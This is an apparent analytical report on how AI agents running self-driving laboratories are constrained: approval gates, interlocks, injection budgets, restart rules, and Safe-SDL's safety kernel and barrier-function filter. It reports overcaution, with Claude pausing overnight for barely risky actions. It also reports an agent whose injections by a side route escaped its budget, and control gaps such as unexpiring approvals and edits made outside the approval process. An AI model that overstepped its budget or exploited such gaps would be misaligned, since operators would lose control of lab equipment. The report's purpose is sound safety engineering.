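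Limits on commands also fall short as a fail-safe default because they block bad commands but do nothing when commands stop arriving. If an agent set a heater to a permitted 80 °C and then stopped sending commands, the heater would stay at 80 °C. The published accounts of MHS do not describe a watchdog timer or similar device that would turn it off.

Strands Agents describes the heartbeats on its own robot network as a way for robots and agents to see who is present. It does not say that a robot stops when the heartbeats stop. An agent can trigger an emergency stop for every robot on the network, but only while the network is working.

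### Six faults before the start

Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University tested whether their MHS system would refuse to start in unsafe conditions. They connected a liquid-handling robot, a robot arm, cameras and a plate reader, which measures light in the small wells of a plastic plate. Three computers with incompatible software controlled the equipment. The plate reader had no programming interface, so its driver had to operate the controls on the screen. Writing the drivers and linking everything took about eight hours, while a supplier usually needs several weeks.

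The researchers then created six faults:

- a missing plate
- a rotated plate
- a plate reader that was busy
- a disconnected camera
- a device that the system could not reach
- an active emergency stop

The system blocked all six before any device moved. According to noze, this is the only published evidence from the pilots about safe behaviour. Encouragingly, a disconnected camera was enough to prevent a start, because the system treated missing information as a fault, as a de-energise-to-trip circuit does.

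But six is a small sample. A system that caught four out of five such faults would have about a one in four chance of catching all six (0.8^6 = 0.26). The start of a run is also the easiest time to refuse, since nothing is moving and nobody has mixed anything yet. If the camera failed while the arm was holding an open plate over the reader, the system would need to put the plate down, because blocking the next command would leave it in mid-air.

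### Waiting for approval

QuEra did not regard the overnight pauses as a serious fault. noze quotes its team as concluding that "an overly cautious agent is preferable to one that is not cautious enough". That is a reasonable judgement for a laser on a test bench, where a pause means losing a night's work but nothing spoils.

Even rare requests for approval can stop most unattended runs. Claude worked through hundreds of short experiments in a night. If it had a 1 per cent chance of asking for approval at each one, and nobody answered, it would get through 300 experiments without a pause on only about one night in 20, and on half of all nights it would stop within the first 69. A laboratory that wants to run experiments overnight therefore has a strong incentive to make the agent ask less often, or to let it proceed if nobody answers, which would turn its requests for approval into notifications.

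An agent choosing to wait is also different from a system making it wait. In noze's account, Claude paused because it judged an action to be risky. It could have judged differently, and a later model might. *Who Gave the AI Control of the Laboratory?* uses the phrase "a functioning control" for an approval requirement that blocks the action until a person answers. That is true of an interlock but less true of an agent's habit of pausing. *A hardware-safety-gated system for LLM-written native ARTIQ control code* (Wang, Qi and colleagues, 2026) describes a more formal arrangement for a trapped-ion experiment. An AI agent can take part, but the system enforces a boundary for each operation between what people authorise and what the agent decides.

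An agent that asks only about risks it recognises will also miss some. At QuEra, Claude stopped for actions that were barely risky, but at the biotechnology company Genentech it repeated an action that was making a problem worse. A preference for caution did not help there because Claude did not understand the danger.

The blog post recommends authorising a defined procedure and a budget of materials in advance, and asking a person only about significant departures. This would avoid most of the overnight pauses and reduce the risk that people approve requests by reflex. Someone would have to decide beforehand which departures are significant.

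### Handing over to a fixed program

QuEra's main result came from a program that Claude wrote but did not run. The company's quantum computers use lasers that must hold their frequency to about one part in a trillion. Vibration and changes in temperature and pressure constantly push a laser off its frequency, and automatic feedback pushes it back. A large disturbance can move the laser to another stable frequency. It then appears to have recovered, but the frequency is wrong, and returning the controls to their old positions does not fix it.

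An expert needed 5 to 10 minutes to restore the right frequency, and sometimes had to drive to the laboratory at night. QuEra had already written a program that copied the expert's steps. It worked 58 per cent of the time and took about 150 seconds, according to noze. QuEra says in a press release that this program could handle only the failures its programmers had thought to list.

QuEra then gave Claude control of a test system worth about $700,000, within limits people had set. Four instances of Claude worked in a cycle. One proposed an improvement, another wrote it into the program, a third ran the program on the laser, and the fourth read the results and decided what to change. People reviewed the work, and QuEra says its laser specialist more than once stopped Claude from pursuing ideas that looked right but were wrong.

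The new program reads the instruments before it acts. If the frequency has barely moved, the program adjusts only one or two controls. To test it, QuEra disturbed the laser in seven ways, 100 times each, without giving the program any information about the disturbance.

| Result | QuEra's figure |
|---|---|
| Recovered at the correct frequency | 695 of 700 trials (99.3 per cent) |
| Time for the easier disturbances | 0.9 to 5.4 seconds |
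| Time for the hardest disturbances | About 10 to 14 seconds |
| Trials in which the program wrongly reported success | 0 |
| Recoveries from disturbances that arose by themselves | 43 of 43 |

Claude took no part in these trials. The 99.3 per cent result therefore applies to a fixed program that engineers can read line by line, and is not evidence that an AI agent can safely run a laboratory alone. Because the program runs without Claude, it should keep working if the internet fails or Anthropic's servers go down, which is an advantage in an unattended laboratory. QuEra had tested the program only on the test system and planned to move it to working machines next.

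In each of the five misses, the program did not report that it had restored the laser, and the laser was back on target before the next trial. The program reports success only if one measurement confirms that the laser is stable and another confirms that its wavelength is correct. The pedal on the train at Waterfall had no second measurement to confirm that a conscious driver was pressing it.

QuEra attributes all five misses to one condition of the test equipment, not to an error in the program's logic. The success rate could therefore be lower wherever that condition is more common. If all five misses involved the same kind of disturbance, the success rate for that kind was 95 per cent. Failing to recover once in 140 attempts is acceptable for a laser, but probably not for a cooling pump on a reactive mixture.

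A fixed program also cannot improvise. Claude's version covers many more situations than the one people wrote, but a broken part or an unfamiliar fault may still make it fail. According to noze, Claude itself could not diagnose problems with the physical hardware because all its information about the equipment came through software. In either case, the best default is to report the failure, as the program did in its five misses.

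QuEra also used Claude to tune the laser, a task in which the AI remains involved while the equipment runs. Claude tried different values for 12 settings that affect one another. Whenever a change made the laser lose its frequency lock, the system detected the loss and reversed the change. In about 12,500 evaluations, the laser never jumped to a different stable frequency. With the final settings, it held its lock for roughly 19 hours. At the previous rate of 1.6 losses an hour, it would have lost the lock about 30 times in that period.

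Reversing the last change is a useful default when doing so can restore the earlier state. It worked for small changes to the laser's settings, but it would not have been enough after a large jump in frequency, and it cannot separate two liquids once they have mixed.

### Trying again

Genentech used MHS to automate a common test that measures how much protein is in a sample. Claude had to find the best speeds for pipetting water and a thicker protein solution. It chose about 140 microlitres a second for water and 10 for the protein solution, which the company's experts considered reasonable. It also recovered by itself when the robot failed to pick up a pipette tip or to detect liquid.

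The protein solution also formed bubbles, which affect the volume a pipette draws up, interfere with the sensors that detect the liquid's surface, and distort the final measurement. When bubbles caused an error, Claude tried again in the same well with different settings, which stirred the liquid and made more bubbles. Genentech's researchers had to explain that the error was physical, not a software bug, and that Claude should move to a clean well and mix less. Claude followed this advice for the rest of the run, and the lesson became part of a reusable set of instructions.

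Retrying is a sensible default for much software, because a web page that fails to load often loads the second time. In a laboratory, retrying is safe if the failed attempt left everything as it was. A robot that misses a pipette tip, for example, can usually reach for it again. In the well of protein solution, each attempt made conditions worse for the next. Retrying after a connection times out is also dangerous, because the pump may have already added the chemical, and a second attempt would then double the dose.

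Tetsuwan Scientific, a laboratory automation company, also had trouble with bubbles. A camera detected them in a tube of reagents, and the system prompted a human operator over Slack to carry the material to a centrifuge and back. *Who Gave the AI Control of the Laboratory?* says that Anthropic's account left out the operator. With nobody in the building, the system would have had to wait, as happens with the A-Lab's alerts.

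Starting again with fresh material avoids the problem that Genentech had. At Carnegie Mellon, the agent worked without human involvement throughout an experiment to measure how a response changed with concentration, using a coloured dye in place of a drug. The highest concentrations saturated the measurement, so the curve fitted the data poorly, with an R² below 0.9 (1 is a perfect fit). The agent threw away the plate, halved the top concentration from 200 to 100 micrograms per millilitre and ran the experiment again on a new plate. The second curve fitted well, and the agent accepted it.

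The researchers had designed the system to make this decision, and an expert would probably have made the same one. But the agent rejected a result, used up a plate and changed the experiment, and a laboratory might want to authorise each of these actions separately. According to the blog post, Carnegie Mellon's published account does not explain how the team set the limits of this authority. Another plate of dye costs little, but a patient's sample may be irreplaceable. An agent that repeats an experiment until the curve looks right can also mistake a lucky result for a real one, so the laboratory has to keep a record of discarded runs.

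### Holding at 4 °C

Zihao Song, a doctoral student at the University of Washington, used MHS to supervise a machine that copies DNA by repeatedly heating and cooling it, and measures the DNA as it accumulates. According to the blog post, the agent monitors the resulting curve and asks the researcher whether to stop or continue. If the researcher says stop, the agent halts the reaction and sets the machine to hold at 4 °C.

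A refrigerator runs at about the same temperature, which slows the enzyme and preserves the DNA for later use. This response fits the idea of a safe state better than the others in these pilots because it suits the material and does not simply switch off the machine. It needs electricity, so it would fail in a long power cut.

The agent does the tedious watching and the researcher makes the decision. Anthropic's summary describes a larger role for the agent, which "halts the procedure at the right moment", and does not mention the question. The difference matters if the researcher is asleep, and neither account covers what happens if the question goes unanswered. Machines of this kind normally stop after a set number of cycles, so the reaction would probably run to its planned end, and a slow or absent supervisor could do little harm.

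Holding works less well for material that keeps changing. When Tetsuwan studied its pipetting precision, it found that about a third of the variation came from evaporation at the edges of the plates. A plate left uncovered overnight while an agent waits for approval would presumably dry out in the same way. The agent could then resume as planned but measure a sample that had changed during the pause.

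### No published test of lost contact in a dangerous step

None of the published accounts describes a test in which Claude or its supervisors became unreachable during a step that would be dangerous to abandon. Carnegie Mellon made a device unreachable, but did so before anything had moved. QuEra's supervisors were unreachable on some nights, but the only result was lost time. QuEra's recovery program ran without Claude throughout, so its trials did not show what would happen if Claude became unreachable partway through a task.

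The materials were also mild. Genentech used water and a protein from cow's blood, Carnegie Mellon used dye, and the University of Washington copied DNA. QuEra's invisible laser beam could perhaps injure someone's eyes, but its trials measured whether the laser returned to the right frequency. Harmless materials are sensible for early tests, but they meant that a wrong default wasted at most some material and time, so the pilots provide little evidence of how often a wrong default would have hurt someone.

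Partners in the project wrote the case studies, and some sell equipment or services that would benefit from its success. They were nevertheless open about several failures, which counts in their favour. The accounts do not always agree. QuEra says its earlier recovery program took two to three weeks to write, while Anthropic says several months. Tetsuwan reports that its predictions beat a manufacturer's specifications in 33 of 45 rounds, while Anthropic reports 31. These discrepancies do not change the main findings, but they are a reason not to rely heavily on the exact figures.

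*Who Gave the AI Control of the Laboratory?* calls for partners to publish every trial, including those they excluded, and to report how much human help each failure needed. It also calls for separate results on rejected commands, conflicting actions, outdated equipment information and withdrawn access. Anthropic says it will build further safety evaluations with its partners and release findings from the preview along with the standard.

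### Matching the response to the material

The pilots' responses differ mainly in what they assume about the material and the fault.

| Default | When it is safe | How it can fail with nobody there |
|---|---|---|
| Refuse to start | Nothing is under way | Material prepared for the run may spoil |
| Wait for approval | The material can stay as it is | It dries, warms or keeps reacting |
| Try again | The failed attempt changed nothing | Each attempt makes the fault worse |
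| Start again with fresh material | Material is plentiful and the agent may change the plan | The agent uses up a scarce sample |
| Reverse the last change | The earlier state is still available | The change was permanent |
| Hold in a stable condition | The laboratory knows a stable condition and can maintain it | The power fails |
| Hand over to a fixed program | The fault resembles those in its tests | An unfamiliar fault defeats it |

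Waiting all night was inconvenient but safe for QuEra's laser. With a heat-producing reaction, waiting would be safe only if the cooling kept running, and repeating the last addition could make matters much worse.

To choose among these responses as faults arise, an agent would have to recognise each fault correctly. At Genentech, Claude mistook a physical problem for a software one. A laboratory can avoid relying on the agent's diagnosis by assigning a default to each step before the run, but only for faults that people have anticipated.

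## Two Toronto systems in which other software authorises the agent's actions

An agent that misreads a fault, as Claude did with Genentech's bubbles, can do less damage if another program can block its commands before they reach the equipment. In two systems from overlapping research groups at the University of Toronto, a language model proposes the next step and conventional software accepts or refuses it. *La Agente Óptima* (Müller, Bai and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that directed a chemistry robot over five days in July. *Closing the Analyze-to-Design Gap* (Liu, Isbrandt and colleagues, 2026) describes one that operated an instrument for analysing chemical samples.

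### A technician has to sign for the vials

La Agente Óptima (Óptima) plans series of experiments, which its developers call campaigns. It writes a program for the repetitive work. The program gets the next conditions to try from a statistical optimiser, sends them to the robot and feeds the result back to the optimiser. The agent steps in when a result is puzzling, something fails or the operator changes the goal.

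The robot is RoboChem-Flex, from a group at the University of Amsterdam. *A flexible and affordable self-driving laboratory for automated reaction optimization* (Pilon, Savino and colleagues, 2026) describes it as a low-cost, modular platform. It pushes 0.65-millilitre slugs of liquid through a narrow reactor lit by LEDs, then measures how much product has formed. According to timestamps in the published session log, the robot was in a time zone six hours ahead of the people instructing the agent, so they could not inspect it in person.

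Óptima's program has to send its requests to RoBridge, a small service on the robot's own computer. RoBridge tracks which of nine phases the robot is in, such as "ready", "running", "stopping" or "error", and refuses any request that does not fit. Each refusal names the current phase and the action that would change it, so the agent can often correct itself. Only one campaign can be active at a time. RoBridge also refuses:

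- a campaign on vials that no technician has certified
- commands to real devices while it is in its default simulation mode
- conditions outside the limits that the equipment currently reports
- a recipe without exactly one limiting reagent, the ingredient that caps how much product can form
- an impossible layout, such as two vials in one slot
- a new vial set-up during a campaign, or a campaign during maintenance

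The live limits proved useful in July, when the operator's files allowed any light intensity from 0 to 100 per cent but the installed reactor accepted only five settings. RoBridge published those five, and the agent used them to plan its experiments.

RoBridge requires a person to check the vials, because a remote agent can't determine through software whether a vial is full. The agent fills in a form listing the chemicals and where the vials should go. RoBridge checks the form for mistakes, including mistyped chemical registry numbers, before it interrupts a technician. It then opens a window on the robot computer's own screen, which nobody can reach over the network. The technician logs in with a PIN, edits the list until it matches what is in the machine, and signs. If nobody comes, the request times out and nothing changes.

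The work therefore cannot proceed without the technician's signature, just as a de-energise-to-trip circuit trips when its signal is missing. But the signature covers only the state of the vials when the technician checked them. Vials run low and some chemicals degrade, yet Müller and colleagues describe no expiry date for the signature.

### Restarting after a crash

The program that runs an experiment can stop unexpectedly without raising an alarm. RoBridge checks on it in the background and whenever someone asks for the robot's status. If RoBridge cannot determine whether the program is still running, it reports "unknown" and leaves the campaign alone, because its designers thought that destroying a live experiment by mistake would be worse than diagnosing a failure late. A watchdog timer, by contrast, treats a missing signal as a fault. RoBridge's choice is reasonable when an experiment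 uses less than a millilitre of liquid, but it is harder to defend for a reaction that needs cooling.

RoBridge is similarly slow to flag a late run. By default, it does so only after the run has taken more than five times as long as usual. Runs in July typically took 40 to 60 minutes, so a hung run could go unreported for more than three hours, and perhaps five.

Once RoBridge has confirmed that the program has stopped running, it usually reconnects the devices and restarts the campaign automatically. The only exceptions are faults that would recur in the same way, such as a configuration error or an impossible recipe. RoBridge therefore treats an unfamiliar fault as temporary until it happens again.

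Müller and colleagues write that two independent budgets limit these restarts, but they explain only one in their account of failures. If the same fault occurs twice in a row, RoBridge stops restarting and calls for a person. It identifies a fault by the type of error and the device involved, and ignores details that vary, such as times and volumes. It stores the count on disk so restarting the server does not clear it. Two alternating faults would never trigger this rule, and the other budget may exist for that case.

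After a restart, RoBridge marks every unfinished run as failed, with a note of what happened, and the agent has to submit it again. If RoBridge's own server restarts during a campaign, the robot goes into the error phase and stays there until a technician completes a new set-up. The designers did not want the software "resuming a fiction", since the stored record would still list the campaign as running.

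Marking a run as failed keeps a half-finished experiment from being mistaken for a result, but it does not remove the liquid, which may still be in the tubes. Müller and colleagues do not say whether an automatic restart flushes the tubes first.

An ordinary stop request lets the current run finish, and RoBridge cannot shorten that run. Some recipes kept the liquid in the reactor for up to 90 minutes, so stopping could take well over an hour. Letting the run finish is probably cleaner for this robot than abandoning a slug halfway, but it does not replace an emergency stop.

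### Five days in July

The campaign's goal was to attach a group containing fluorine to a small molecule. Yield, the share of the starting material that becomes product, rose from 30.0 per cent in the best of six opening experiments to 58.8 per cent in the 21st of 23. A human-directed campaign on the same equipment had reached 63.9 per cent by the time it had spent as much on materials as Óptima did, and 70.9 per cent in 50 experiments. The agent's operators contacted it often, sending 69 messages in all. The robot worked for 34 of the 128 hours and was idle for the rest, mostly at night and during a 45-hour stop to prepare the hardware.

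The first run failed because two measurement settings did not match. The request had passed RoBridge's checks, and the mistake appeared only in the measuring instrument's error message. Before the agent could intervene, its own monitoring program had queued a duplicate with the same mistake. The agent asked RoBridge to stop but then changed the wrong setting, and the operator had to point out which one to correct.

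On the evening of 26 July the operator asked for eight more measurements overnight. One succeeded, with the record yield of 58.8 per cent. The next, run R0068, ended in a software error and returned no data. The agent's program could retry a failed measurement only if there was some sign of product, so it stopped and waited. The operator restarted it nearly 12 hours after the overnight session began.

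The program was right to stop, but the operator treated the error as a false alarm and told the agent to count it as another random measurement failure and retry up to three times. The retry worked, but three of the next four experiments gave no product, and the one after that failed as the robot was shutting down. A technician then advised discarding everything from R0068 onwards, so the override wasted six runs. The next campaign's name includes the words "fresh refilled stocks", which suggests that the problem was in the vials, though Müller and colleagues do not confirm this.

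Another safeguard missed the same problem. The program was supposed to halt after five results in a row with no product, but there were never more than two bad results in a row. If a fault spoils three runs in five at random, any particular five consecutive runs have only about an 8 per cent chance of all failing (0.6^5).

Retrying also raised doubts about one result the campaign kept. An experiment failed its quality check twice, with apparent yields of 27 and 26 per cent. The agent advised against a third attempt, but the operator asked for one, and it passed with 45 per cent. Only the passing value went to the optimiser. That value may well be accurate, but repeating experiments only when they fail the check favours results that pass by chance.

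On 29 July the agent lost contact with RoBridge. Its program kept checking the status of the current run until the operator told it to stop. The agent sent no new commands and recorded the run as neither finished nor failed. This was right, because the command may have run fully, partly or not at all. The run never returned a result. RoBridge and the robot's software are on the same computer, so the experiment could have finished without the agent, but the published record does not cover what the robot did.

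The supporting information lists seven runs excluded from the final set of 23, but the run numbers in the session log suggest there were 14. The agent's campaign was claimed to be 13 per cent cheaper than the human-directed one, a saving of about €30. At the average cost of materials, 14 extra runs would add about €60. The human-directed campaign may also have had discarded runs.

### Approving a budget in advance

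Liu and colleagues used a liquid chromatography–mass spectrometry instrument, which separates a mixture into its components and measures the mass of their molecules, to find out which of six oxidant systems produced the largest amount of an orange dye. People mixed 28 samples by hand, including four controls, let them react for 16 hours, stopped the reactions chemically and filtered the mixtures. The agent then chose which samples to inject, read the data and ranked the oxidants. Because the reactions had already been stopped, an interruption could not leave one running.

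Before a campaign, the agent drafts its limits: the objective, how to measure success, the instrument method, the volume of each injection, the samples it may use and the maximum number of injections. A researcher approves them once. A separate switch, labelled "Agent execution", must also be on. The agent can then submit injections without asking about each one.

QuEra's Claude often waited overnight for an answer. Advance approval lets somebody answer during the day, and the budget limits the damage if the answer was wrong. An unsupervised agent limited to 20 injections of 0.2 microlitres each, by an approved method, could waste some instrument time and very little else. However, the approval does not expire, so a stalled campaign could resume days later on samples that have changed.

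The size of the budget also affects how the agent uses it. Liu and colleagues replayed the campaign on stored data, with Claude Opus 5 choosing the samples. With smaller budgets, it typically measured the best sample at about its seventh injection, compared with an average of 14.5 for a random order. In the one replay whose budget covered all 28 samples, it worked through the plate in sequence and reached the best sample at the 21st injection.

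Every request passes through a chain of checks:

1. Software in the agent's own process checks the emergency stop, the execution switch, the approved limits and the method.
2. A server checks that the user has access to the project and that the sample exists, and creates a record before the job joins the queue.
3. A service on the instrument's computer reserves the instrument, compares the method with its own approved list, and checks the queue and the instrument's state.
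4. The software asks for the instrument's status immediately after submission, to catch a failed start.

As Liu and colleagues describe it, only the agent's own process checks the injection budget. The language model cannot skip that check, but a bug in the process could affect both the agent and its limit. The approved list of methods is less exposed to such a bug because the instrument's computer enforces it separately.

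The service on that computer also provides heartbeats. Liu and colleagues do not explain what happens when the heartbeats stop, so it is unclear whether stopping triggers anything or the heartbeats only show that the service is running.

The emergency stop blocks new injections and holds back the messages that wake the agent until a person releases the stop. An injection already under way still runs to the end, which takes about seven minutes with the standard method. Another control, labelled "Stop", cancels whatever the agent is doing at that moment. Nobody used either control during the campaign.

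### Twelve refusals, then eight hours alone

The agent called its software tools 465 times in the main campaign. The checks refused or deferred 12 of those requests.

| Reason | Refusals | Where the check runs |
|---|---|---|
| The agent repeated an identical request | 3 | Agent's process |
| The sample was already in the queue | 3 | Agent's process |
| The campaign already existed | 2 | Agent's process |
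| Another session had reserved the instrument | 2 | Instrument's computer |
| The execution switch was off | 1 | Agent's process |
| The instrument's queue was full | 1 | Instrument's computer |

Half of the refusals prevented the agent from making the same request twice, a mistake that Óptima's monitoring program had no safeguard against. Only one refusal was for a missing human permission, and the agent responded by posting its request in the project's chat room, where the researcher could review it and turn the switch on.

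The longest period without a message from a researcher was 8 hours and 27 minutes. In that time the agent submitted 13 samples and analysed 16 results. Its final ranking put potassium permanganate far ahead and agreed with a separate analysis in the manufacturer's software.

All 12 refusals came in the first 52 minutes of the campaign, so at least the last seven and a half hours of the unattended period passed without one. The agent stayed within its limits when little went wrong, but this is weak evidence of how the system would behave in an unattended emergency.

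The campaign can continue by itself after a software restart, because a background program starts the agent each time a measurement arrives, and the agent reconstructs the state of the campaign from saved records. RoBridge instead waits for a technician after its server restarts. Both choices suit their equipment. A finished sample in a sealed plate changes little during a short interruption, and the records show which samples are already in the queue, whereas RoBridge's flow reactor may contain a half-reacted slug.

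### A limit changed outside the approval

About 20 minutes after approving the campaign, the researcher decided to have every sample measured and raised the limit from 20 injections to 30. The interface offered no way to amend an approved campaign, so the new limit was entered directly into the campaign record. Liu and colleagues report this as a limitation of their design.

The person entitled to set the limit had changed it, so nobody lost control of the agent. But the software enforces whatever number is in the record without checking whether it was approved, so a mistaken edit or one by an intruder would also have taken effect. Liu and colleagues designed the agent so that it cannot change its limits, but they do not describe a test of whether it could reach the record by the route that person used. The campaign ended after 20 injections, so the original limit would have been enough.

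RoBridge has a partial remedy for this kind of edit. Its log stores a digital fingerprint of the robot's recorded state before and after each change, and each entry also includes a fingerprint of the previous entry. An edit that bypasses the log should leave a mismatch, which helps an investigator afterwards but does not stop the next command.

Another gap in the budget was that 12 of the 32 injections did not count towards it. The agent made 11 of these one at a time before the campaign began, through a direct route that needs only the execution switch, and the other was an injection of plain solvent. These injections were harmless and probably useful, but a budget limits an agent's use of the instrument only if injections by every route count towards it.

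### PUDA leaves recovery to the agent

PUDA, the Singapore system from July 2026 that offers agents a catalogue of named commands, gives the agent a larger role in dealing with faults than the Toronto systems do. The Toronto systems give the agent reasons for refusals so that it can submit a better request, but Ren and colleagues want PUDA's agent to handle hardware failures as well. PUDA returns each error as structured data, and the agent can then look up which machines are connected, read their current state, reset a device if its driver has a reviewed command for that, and write a new plan. Laboratories can choose to require human approval for riskier actions, such as heating a reactor or applying a voltage.

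This arrangement could save many of the nights Óptima lost. An agent can respond to a combination of faults that no programmer listed, and PUDA breaks the work into small commands, so the record shows which step failed. But recovery depends on a correct diagnosis, and in July even an experienced operator mistook a serious fault for random noise. An agent with permission to reset and retry could repeat that mistake several times overnight.

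PUDA's approach also depends on the agent being there to read the error. If the agent loses its connection, the message can wait in a queue, but Ren and colleagues describe no standard response for the equipment in the meantime. They mention several laboratories that use PUDA but give no count of faults or recoveries, so nobody can yet compare its record with the Toronto systems'.

### Records, samples, equipment and people

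All three systems protect their records more thoroughly than anything else.

| | RoBridge | Liu and colleagues' system | PUDA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Records | Tamper-evident log; interrupted runs count as failed | Saved history of every request and result | Linked records with a fingerprint of the project's data |
| Samples and reagents | Rejects faulty recipes before they use anything | Injection budget; blocks duplicates | Checks each command's inputs; optional approval |
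| Equipment | Live limits; one campaign at a time | Approved methods; one user at a time | Reviewed drivers |
| People | No campaign during maintenance | Left to the laboratory's own interlocks | Left to interlocks, procedures and supervisors |

RoBridge does the most to protect people, but someone has to turn on its maintenance phase in software. Müller and colleagues don't describe a door switch that would turn it on automatically. The phase also appears to be available only between campaigns, so a worker who needs to reach into the machine during a run has to request a stop and wait.

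None of these checks determines whether the chemistry itself is dangerous. Liu and colleagues acknowledge this gap in their own system and suggest adding a separate agent to assess chemical hazards before a researcher approves the limits.

Neither Toronto paper states the physical condition of pumps, heaters and reagents after a stop. RoBridge's computer controls syringe pumps, gas lines and a powerful lamp, but "error" describes only the information the software has and who has to act next, not whether the lamp is off or the pumps have stopped. Liu and colleagues' instrument uses 325 °C gas and 3,500 volts while measuring. Its own control software presumably has a standby routine, but the paper does not describe one.

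This mattered little in either project because the quantities were small. Over 23 experiments, Óptima's robot used about half a gram of trifluoroacetic anhydride, the corrosive liquid that supplied the fluorine. If the reactor held a litre of a heat-producing mixture, a technician responding to an "error" message would need to know whether the cooling was still on before opening the enclosure.

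## Safe-SDL: a proposal for checking every action before and during execution

Researchers at the Shanghai Innovation Institute and partner institutions published *Safe-SDL* in February 2026. The proposal bases its checks on the physical condition of the laboratory because software can report that a reactor is "running" while the mixture inside it overheats. The Toronto systems mostly leave out the laboratory's physical condition.

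Safe-SDL addresses the "syntax-to-safety gap", in which an AI model can write a command that a machine accepts but that is dangerous to carry out. For example, a request to add all of an ingredient at once may name a real pump and a permitted volume, yet make the mixture heat up faster than the cooling system can cool it. PUDA's check of types and ranges would pass this request, because the danger depends on what is already in the vessel and how warm it is.

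Safe-SDL would check actions in two places. A program called the safety kernel, which sits between the AI planner and the instruments, would allow or block each action before it starts. A filter on dedicated hardware next to the instruments would then adjust commands while they run.

### Limits on the state of the laboratory

The safety kernel uses an operational design domain, a term from self-driving cars for the conditions in which a car's automation is meant to work. In Safe-SDL, the domain is a set of limits on the laboratory's state, x, a list of numbers that includes temperatures, pressures, robot positions, stocks of material and progress through the procedure. Each limit is written as a function c(x) that is zero or negative when the laboratory is within the limit. For a temperature ceiling of 80 °C, c(x) = T − 80, which is −10 at 70 °C and 5 at 85 °C. The laboratory is inside its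 domain only if every c(x) is zero or negative.

The framework's designers give examples for several kinds of laboratory:

- The pressure in a vessel stays below 80 per cent of its rated bursting pressure.
- Any two materials in contact are compatible.
- An inert atmosphere contains less than 50 parts per million of oxygen.
- A BSL-2 room stays at a lower pressure than its surroundings.

A gauge is enough to check some of these limits, but checking whether materials are compatible requires extensive knowledge of chemistry. A store of 200 chemicals contains 19,900 possible pairs, and a self-driving laboratory's purpose may be to try pairs that nobody has tested. The fail-safe choice is to treat an unknown pair as incompatible, which would block much of the laboratory's work until a person had reviewed it. For new reactions, Safe-SDL recommends cautious assumptions about heat until experiments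 provide better figures.

RABIT, a tool from 2024, already checked commands to robot arms in self-driving laboratories against rules. *LabGuard* (2026) describes a way to turn written laboratory rules, such as a ban on mixing a substance with sodium hypochlorite (bleach), into programs that watch for violations. This saves programming work but covers only the hazards that somebody has written down.

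A laboratory can also leave its domain without any command. If the exhaust fan in a BSL-2 room fails, the room breaks its pressure limit, and refusing new experiments does not restore the pressure. The kernel could even block a corrective command, because it tests the whole path from the current state to the intended one. A command to cool a reactor from 82 °C would fail a strict test against an 80 °C ceiling because the path starts above the limit. Safe-SDL describes no exception for corrective commands.

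### Cutting a command down to a safe size

The filter can handle this case because it uses both the temperature and its rate of change. It uses a control barrier function, h, which measures the distance to a limit. The function is positive inside the safe region, zero at its edge and negative outside. For the 80 °C ceiling, h = 80 − T, where T is the temperature in °C.

The filter limits how fast h may fall, and the limit becomes stricter as h approaches zero. In the simplest form of the rule, h may fall no faster than γh, where γ is a constant that engineers choose. For temperature, the heating rate dT/dt must therefore be no more than γ(80 − T). The table uses an illustrative γ of 0.1 per minute and an AI system that always requests heating at 3 °C per minute.

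| Temperature | h | Fastest heating allowed, per minute | What the filter sends |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 °C | 30 | 3 °C | 3 °C, as requested |
| 70 °C | 10 | 1 °C | 1 °C |
| 78 °C | 2 | 0.2 °C | 0.2 °C |
| 80 °C | 0 | None | Hold the temperature |
| 82 °C | −2 | None | Cool by 0.2 °C |

A reactor that started at 70 °C and always heated as fast as the rule allowed would reach 76.3 °C after 10 minutes and 79.5 °C after 30, but never 80 °C.

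With one heater and one limit, the filter lowers an excessive request to the highest permitted value. With several controls, it chooses the permitted combination closest to the AI system's request. In the paper's notation, this is the command u that minimises ‖u − u_AI‖², the squared distance from the AI system's command, while satisfying the rule for every limit. A request that already satisfies all the rules passes unchanged.

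If γ were 0.5, the reactor could heat at up to 5 °C per minute at 70 °C, so the request for 3 °C would pass. The reactor would then approach the ceiling faster, and the equipment would have to slow it more sharply over the last few degrees, which might not be possible with a heater that stays hot after it is switched off.

Safe-SDL argues that making the smallest necessary change to a command preserves its scientific purpose. That is often true, but even a small change can affect the sample substantially. For example, heating from 70 to 78 °C takes less than three minutes at 3 °C per minute, but about 16 minutes under the filter. The longer heating might produce a different substance, so the AI system needs the actual temperatures, just as GPT-5 needed the actual incubation times at Ginkgo.

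The mathematical guarantee also assumes accurate and continuous measurements. If a thermometer reads 3 °C too low, a mixture at 81 °C appears to be 78 °C, and the filter allows it to get hotter. Real sensors and controls work at intervals, so the temperature can change between readings.

### When no command is safe

The filter can choose only among commands that the equipment can carry out. *Safe-SDL* states that the controls must have "sufficient influence" over the quantities that matter for safety. At every point in the safe region, at least one available command must satisfy the rule.

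Suppose the mixture is at 78 °C and the reaction warms it by 1 °C per minute with the heater off, while the limit is 0.2 °C per minute. The filter needs 0.8 °C per minute of cooling, and a working cooling system can provide up to 4 °C per minute. If the cooling pump fails, the mixture warms at five times the permitted rate whatever the filter does. The calculation then has no solution, and the guarantee no longer applies. The filter's published equations do not specify what it should send to the equipment in that case. The peroxides at Crosby were in a similar position once every form of cooling had failed.

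Protection then has to come from decisions made earlier. For materials laboratories, Safe-SDL recommends limiting the available energy so that the temperature stays within what the materials can tolerate even if cooling fails completely. It also recommends rupture discs and relief valves, which release excess pressure even if the control system has failed.

Limiting the energy that unreacted ingredients can release protects against a danger that a thermometer cannot detect. Suppose two vessels are both at 60 °C, but without cooling, the unreacted ingredients could heat one to 75 °C and the other to 100 °C. The simple barrier function gives h = 20 for both. A more useful one would include the heat still to come and stop the laboratory from adding more of an ingredient until enough of it had reacted. For an unattended laboratory, a limit on this heat is a better condition for starting a step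 than a working cooling pump, because the pump may fail an hour later.

### Transactions that cannot be undone

Many laboratory actions, such as adding a liquid or moving a plate, are discrete steps that a filter cannot simply slow down. For these, Safe-SDL borrows the idea of a transaction from databases. A bank transfer takes money from one account and adds it to another. If the second half fails, the database cancels the first, so the money never disappears. Safe-SDL's transaction protocol, CRUTD, would treat each physical action similarly:

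1. **Create:** the AI system requests a change, and the software logs the request and the reasoning behind it.
2. **Read:** the software reserves the equipment and materials, and records the current sensor readings.
3. **Undergo:** a simulation predicts the whole course of the change, including any brief violation on the way.
4. **Test:** the kernel compares the prediction with the limits.
5. **Do:** the instruments carry out the action, and the software aborts it if the readings depart too far from the prediction.

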